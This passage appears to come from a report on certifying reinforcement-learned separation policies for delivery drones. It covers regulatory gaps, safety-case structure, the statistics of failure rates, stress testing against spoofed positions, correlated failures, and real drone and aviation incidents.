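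The reporting duties have a similar gap. Operators would have to report a cybersecurity incident within 96 hours if it involved unauthorised access or caused a loss of control. If a spoofed position brought two drones within 50 m of each other, but the attack then ended and both completed their deliveries, the operator might have nothing to report, because nobody entered a network and no drone clearly lost control. The 96 hours also run from the incident, not its discovery, and an operator may need longer than that to notice a slow drift in old flight records. Regulators could therefore learn little about how often such near misses occur.

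In crewed aviation, the FAA treats interference with satellite navigation partly as an operational hazard. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, describes an FAA guide that covers accidental as well as deliberate causes. In 2022, for example, an unauthorised transmitter made satellite navigation unreliable for several aircraft near Denver. The association urges pilots to report suspected interference, but a learned policy will not flag it unless engineers add a detector.

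The AI Act is the most explicit European text on adversarial inputs. Its Article 15 requires measures against inputs designed to make a model err, and names adversarial examples. It treats them as a cybersecurity matter, and its requirements will reach aviation only through rules that EASA has not yet finished. SORA's main method leaves out most security questions, though JARUS has published a separate extension on cyber safety. Risk ratios for detect-and-avoid systems normally come from simulations with ordinary sensor errors, so they do not cover deliberately false inputs as either a safety or a security matter.

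### Performance targets or rules on learning

Regulators could keep to performance targets or add requirements for how developers train and test a control policy. Meachum makes the practical case for targets in FedScoop's report, saying that the transport department delayed Part 108 partly to avoid locking itself into one technology and being "tied in knots" when a better one arrives. Some industry representatives told the FAA much the same at its listening sessions in January 2026.

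The research on false observations partly supports this argument. A rule written a few years ago might have required adversarial training with errors from the critic's gradient, which ruined the performance of some of Zhang and colleagues' simulated robots. It could also have excluded Zongo and Wei's observation filter, which needs no robust training. Nobody yet knows which method works best on real aircraft, so requiring one of them would be premature.

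Broad targets leave much open to interpretation. Crowell & Moring warn that US contractors have already had this problem with similar cybersecurity rules. Risk ratios are also open to interpretation, because without a specified set of errors, two manufacturers could claim the same ratio after tests of very different difficulty.

The most useful rule would therefore define the errors used in the test and leave the training method open. It could set the size, direction and duration of the position errors, how many drones they affect at once, and whether they hide danger or create false alarms. The same errors could then be used to test a reinforcement-learned policy, a policy with a filter and a conventional controller. Under Part 108, an industry standard could include such a list without a change to the regulation, if the FAA accepted the standard.

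## What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. To make one, the developer must write down assumptions, which a reviewer can then challenge. This is especially useful where the rules barely cover learned policies.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides patterns for safety arguments and a process for producing the evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning. Developers set safety requirements for the whole system, translate them into requirements for the learned component, plan the training and tests, train the policy, verify it, and check it again once it is installed. A separate team writes the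 verification plan and withholds it from the developers so they cannot tune the policy to pass. If a requirement is not met, the developers return to an earlier stage.

### A case for the delivery drone

Suppose a company wants to use the separation policy of Zongo and colleagues in one city district. It might claim that its drones will have fewer than one NMAC per million flight hours, even when some reported positions are false. The argument for this claim has five steps.

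| What the company must establish | Evidence that would serve | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions | Records of the district's traffic, weather and satellite reception, compared with the simulator | The simulation has two routes, one type of drone and no crewed aircraft |
| The errors and attackers considered | Measured errors, including how long they last, and a written limit on what an attacker can change | The position errors come from a car at street level, and the simulated ones do not persist |
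| Safe behaviour within those limits | Simulated flights, searches for failures and, where possible, proofs | There are only 100 episodes per corruption rate and no tests with slow drift |
| Recognition that the drone has left those limits | Detection rates and delays at an acceptable false-alarm rate | The design has no detector |
| A safe response | Flight tests of a fallback that works without satellite positions, for one drone and for many at once | The design has no fallback |

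The steps also have to leave no gaps between them. If the policy can tolerate position errors of up to 40 m and the detector reliably detects only those above 60 m, a 50 m error is too large for the policy and may go undetected.

Imrie and colleagues judge both training data and simulators by their relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. A simulator that omits slow drift fails the test of completeness.

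*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that an airliner's anti-collision system must check an ADS-B position by radio interrogation before using it to avoid a collision. The system measures the other aircraft's distance from the time its reply takes to arrive, so it can recognise a false position without relying on satellites. A small drone that depends on Remote ID alone has no such check.

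### When random tests pass and targeted tests fail

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated wheeled vehicle, trained with DDPG to deliver goods. It has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

| Result | Developers' 1,000 random trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
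|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.9 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both sets of random trials but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the planning stage.

A team could easily misread these figures. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate from about 57% to 63%, so it does not establish that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The 57.6% in the targeted trials does not prove that it fails, either. The time in unsafe zones is clearer evidence of a problem, but the requirement applies to each mission and the tests report only averages, so an average of 15.9 steps could include many missions above 20.

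### Three million hours without a failure

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred episodes without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3% per episode. The same rule applies to flight hours. To support a claim of less than one failure per million hours, the company needs about three million hours without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. A fleet that makes 5,000 flights of 20 minutes a day would take about five years to fly three million hours.

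Each episode contains more flight time than a single flight, but this does not help much. Zongo and Wei's simulations had about 65 aircraft per episode. If each aircraft flew a full 10 km route at cruising speed, 100 episodes would contain about 900 flight hours. With no failures, those hours would support a claim that the failure rate is below one per 300 hours, a limit more than 3,000 times the target.

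Test flights alone could not demonstrate that airliners are safe. Katz and colleagues estimate that airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, compared with one per 4 million for private and other general aviation in the United States. Demonstrating the airliner rate directly would take about two billion flight hours without a collision, or 26 years of the world's jet traffic.

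Developers therefore simulate encounters drawn from statistical models of real traffic. For ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, some of these models came from nine months of radar tracks over the United States. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that one set of simulations contained more than 75 million encounters. There may be too little data to build such a model for a new type of aircraft, and Katz and colleagues say developers must then rely on expert judgement.

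*Importance sampling* reduces the number of simulations by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality, then giving each one less weight. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, and the policy fails in 1% of these. The overall failure rate is one in a million, so a million ordinary simulations would produce about one failure. If half of the simulated encounters are dangerous, 10,000 simulations produce about 50. Each then counts as 0.0002 of a failure, because dangerous encounters are 5,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality. The estimate is again one in a million:

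$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 0.000001$$

The method works only if the engineers generate the right encounters. If the policy also fails in situations the simulation almost never produces, the estimate will probably be too low. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of samples, but *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) warns that rare-event simulations commonly rely on simplified probability models.

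### Why these figures do not cover an attacker

These calculations assume that test conditions occur about as often as they will in service, or that the engineers know how to reweight them. An attacker chooses the conditions and can cause a rare failure every time. Suppose one pattern of false positives always causes an NMAC but arises naturally only once in ten million flight hours. The policy could still meet the target of one in a million, and there is a 74% chance that the pattern would never appear in three million hours of testing.

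Importance sampling has the same limitation, because it gives very little weight to failures whose natural causes are rare. The company therefore needs a separate claim about attacks, such as "no attacker who can shift reported positions by up to 60 m can cause an NMAC". To support it, engineers have to search for the worst-case attack or prove that no attack within that limit can cause an NMAC.

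### Searching for the worst case

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to make the system under test fail. At each step, the search chooses the events that an ordinary simulation would leave to chance, such as a pilot's turns and climbs. It receives a large reward for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and otherwise a penalty that grows the farther apart the aircraft stay. It also receives more reward for likely events, so it looks for the most probable failure.

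Lee and colleagues applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X. It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Given the same computing time, ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters started from dangerous positions and many of the failures required very unusual flying.

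The simulated sensors had no noise, so these results are not evidence about false observations. For the delivery drone, the search could choose the position errors, with a limit on how fast they grow so that it also tries slow drifts. It would look for probable accidents if it were rewarded for likely events, and for the best attack otherwise.

An attack can also work without any false data. Bertoin, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous drone interception with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated aircraft to divert a delivery drone that used ACAS Xu. The attacker flew near the drone, and the drone's avoidance turns took it to the wrong place. An attacker with a top speed 2.5 times the drone's succeeded in 94% of simulations, while one slower than the drone almost never did. The simulations used a flat map and allowed only horizontal avoidance. ACAS Xu turned the drone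 away from traffic as designed, so a search that counted only NMACs could have missed the problem. The safety case has to define failure broadly enough to include a drone that avoids every collision but ends up where an attacker wants it.

A search that finds a failure proves that one exists, at least in the simulator, but finding none does not prove that none exists. For the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no near mid-air collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures, and *Evaluation as Evolution* says that they often work poorly when many vehicles interact.

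Engineers can make an unsuccessful search more informative by first running it on a policy with known weaknesses. The nominal policy of Zongo and colleagues would be a good test, because their adversary often defeats it at high corruption rates. If a new search cannot defeat the nominal policy under the same limits, its failure to defeat the robust policy is very little evidence of robustness. If it can, the robust policy's survival is better evidence, but only for that search, computing time and limits on the errors.

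### From simulation to flight

Zongo and colleagues' simulator treats each drone as a point whose speed changes by the full 2.57 m/s as soon as the policy issues a command. A real drone takes time to respond. In the earlier example of two drones 150 m apart, a rear drone that starts slowing after three seconds stops closing at a gap of about 105 m. If it responds one second later, the gap falls to about 95 m, which is an NMAC.

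The simulated broadcasts are also synchronous, so every drone receives all positions at the same moment. If two real drones are equally far from a crossing, both flying towards it at 20 m/s, and each receives the other's position one second late, the other drone will appear to each to be 20 m farther from the crossing than it is. Both may then continue.

All the drones in Zongo and colleagues' simulator are identical and run the same policy. A drone may therefore learn to hold its speed because its neighbours always slow down. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that their training cannot distinguish one drone's contribution to safe separation from its neighbour's. Such a policy could do well in the simulator and fail when it meets another company's drone. Tests should include neighbours with different policies, conventional controllers, and aircraft that never give way.

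Flight tests can reveal some of these differences. Developers of ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests to correct the simulator and find problems, not to demonstrate a failure rate. Even 279 perfect encounters would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about 1%. A later nine-month evaluation in ordinary flights across the United States led to further changes in the alerts and tracking.

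A drone company could fly selected encounters with the drones safely separated by height, add false positions in software, and compare the horizontal gaps with those in the simulator. If the real drones consistently came closer together than the simulated ones, the company would need to correct the simulator and repeat the simulated tests.

### Sharing the air with crewed aircraft

In *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied policies for a ground-based service that keeps drones and air taxis apart from each other and from non-cooperative aircraft, including crewed ones. They trained some policies with position noise, lost communications and sensor defects. The most resilient policy had a third as many critical safety violations as a policy trained in ideal conditions.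 However, they concluded that adding drones to existing airspace "remains hazardous" when the service can look only a short time ahead.

The delivery drone would have the same problem. If a light aeroplane approaches it head-on at 60 m/s, the two close at 80 m/s. The drone's observation includes only aircraft within 500 m, so it has five seconds before the gap reaches 100 m. Braking to its minimum speed takes about that long and delays the NMAC by only about half a second. Katz and colleagues report that changing speed helps little in the last moments before a collision but may help more if done earlier. The drone would have to detect crewed aircraft much farther away, or be able to climb or turn.

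Crewed aircraft can also have false readings. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026), a failed instrument probably made the helicopter's pilots think they were 100 feet (30 m) lower than they were. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also found many other causes.

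### Failures that coincide

Layers of protection multiply safety only if they fail independently. Suppose tactical separation fails in one encounter in 1,000 and last-moment collision avoidance in one in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in one encounter in 100,000. But if both rely on the same satellite position, one fault can defeat them together. Let $c$ be the probability of such a fault, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the layers' failure rates without it. The probability that both fail is

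$$c + (1-c)\,p_1 p_2$$

If the shared fault occurs in one encounter in 10,000, the result is about 11 in 100,000, which is 11 times the simple product. Making the second layer ten times as reliable would reduce this only to about 10 in 100,000. During a successful attack on satellite navigation, $c$ may be close to 1, in which case the second layer adds almost no protection.

A shared policy causes a similar problem. Two drones in conflict normally have two chances to avoid a near mid-air collision, because often only one needs to slow down. If each independently misses the danger one time in ten, both miss it one time in a hundred. But if they run the same policy and their false positions make the gap look equally safe to both, they may both miss it one time in ten.

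Lee and colleagues found a failure of this kind among three aircraft with identical anti-collision systems. Each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two about whether to climb or descend. All three systems then gave their pilots the same vertical speed, so the aircraft came closer without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew this could happen in rare cases.

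On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same crane in Arizona, which workers had put up about two hours before the first impact. The operator was still assessing that impact when the second drone hit, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The times given there and by the NTSB (2025) put the impacts about nine minutes apart. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* gives the first drone's planned height as about 200 feet (61 m), well below the top of the crane's 300-foot boom. Whatever the cause, the second accident was far more likely once the first had happened than an average accident rate would suggest.

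A set-up error can affect an even larger group. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), a 2024 drone show began with its whole flight area 59 feet (18 m) out of place, closer to the spectators. The pilot lost control of 43 drones but continued the show, and later said intervening could have created more hazards. One drone seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. A fleet's fallback therefore needs testing with many drones in trouble at once.

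Layers can also conflict. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted the advice of their anti-collision system. A separation policy and a last-moment avoidance system need a fixed rule for which takes priority.

### Changes after approval

In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones stopped their propellers in flight during tests in Oregon. The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025) reports that the shutdowns happened four minutes apart, at heights of 217 and 183 feet (66 and 56 m). According to the NTSB, quoted in DroneDJ (2025), a new software installation led to an incorrect altitude reading, so the drones wrongly registered a landing. Amazon had removed the switches that physically detect a landing. DroneDJ attributes the false readings to rain, but FLYING reports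 that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

None of these accounts mentions a learned policy, but the same danger would apply to one. An update to other software can change the policy's observations, and removing a sensor can remove the only check on them. The company would have to review the safety case after either change, even if the policy stayed the same.

Retraining weakens the old evidence further, because the new policy may fail in different situations. Suppose the fleet described above flies about 50,000 hours a month and the company retrains its policy monthly. If only the current version's hours count, a month without failures supports no stronger claim than a failure rate below about one in 17,000 hours.

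In *differential* stress testing, engineers run an old and a new system through the same encounters and look for cases where only the new one fails. Lee and colleagues compared an ACAS X prototype with TCAS, the older system that airliners carry, from 2,700 starting situations. They found 28 paths in which only ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. So a system can be safer overall and still fail where its predecessor succeeded. Engineers could run the same comparison on a retrained drone policy, using false positions, and keep every failure they find as a permanent test.

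Monitoring in service can reveal problems that these tests miss. TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast a report whenever they advise a manoeuvre, and researchers and regulators study the reports to find faults. Drones could report their avoidance manoeuvres in the same way, but a record of reported positions can miss the most important events. In the earlier example, two drones came within 25 m of each other while their observations showed 109 m. Their logs would not show the NMAC, but independent tracking of at least some flights, for example by ground radar, would reveal it. Imrie and colleagues also recommend recording sequences of behaviour, because a reinforcement-learning failure can develop over many steps.

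Small incidents may receive little outside investigation. After an Amazon MK30 drone cut an internet cable in Texas in November 2025, Amazon reported the incident and the FAA investigated, but the NTSB did not. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that another MK30 hit a cable and a garage in Michigan during take-off in November 2026. The FAA is investigating, but the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate when the article appeared.

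Before the Washington collision, the FAA had reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft, but the NTSB's chair said her agency was the first to draw attention to them. A safety case should therefore not only provide for collecting reports but also state in advance which events would suspend the approval. If the true rate were one NMAC per million hours, the chance of one in the first 10,000 hours would be about 1%, so a single early NMAC would be good reason to stop flying and re-examine the case.
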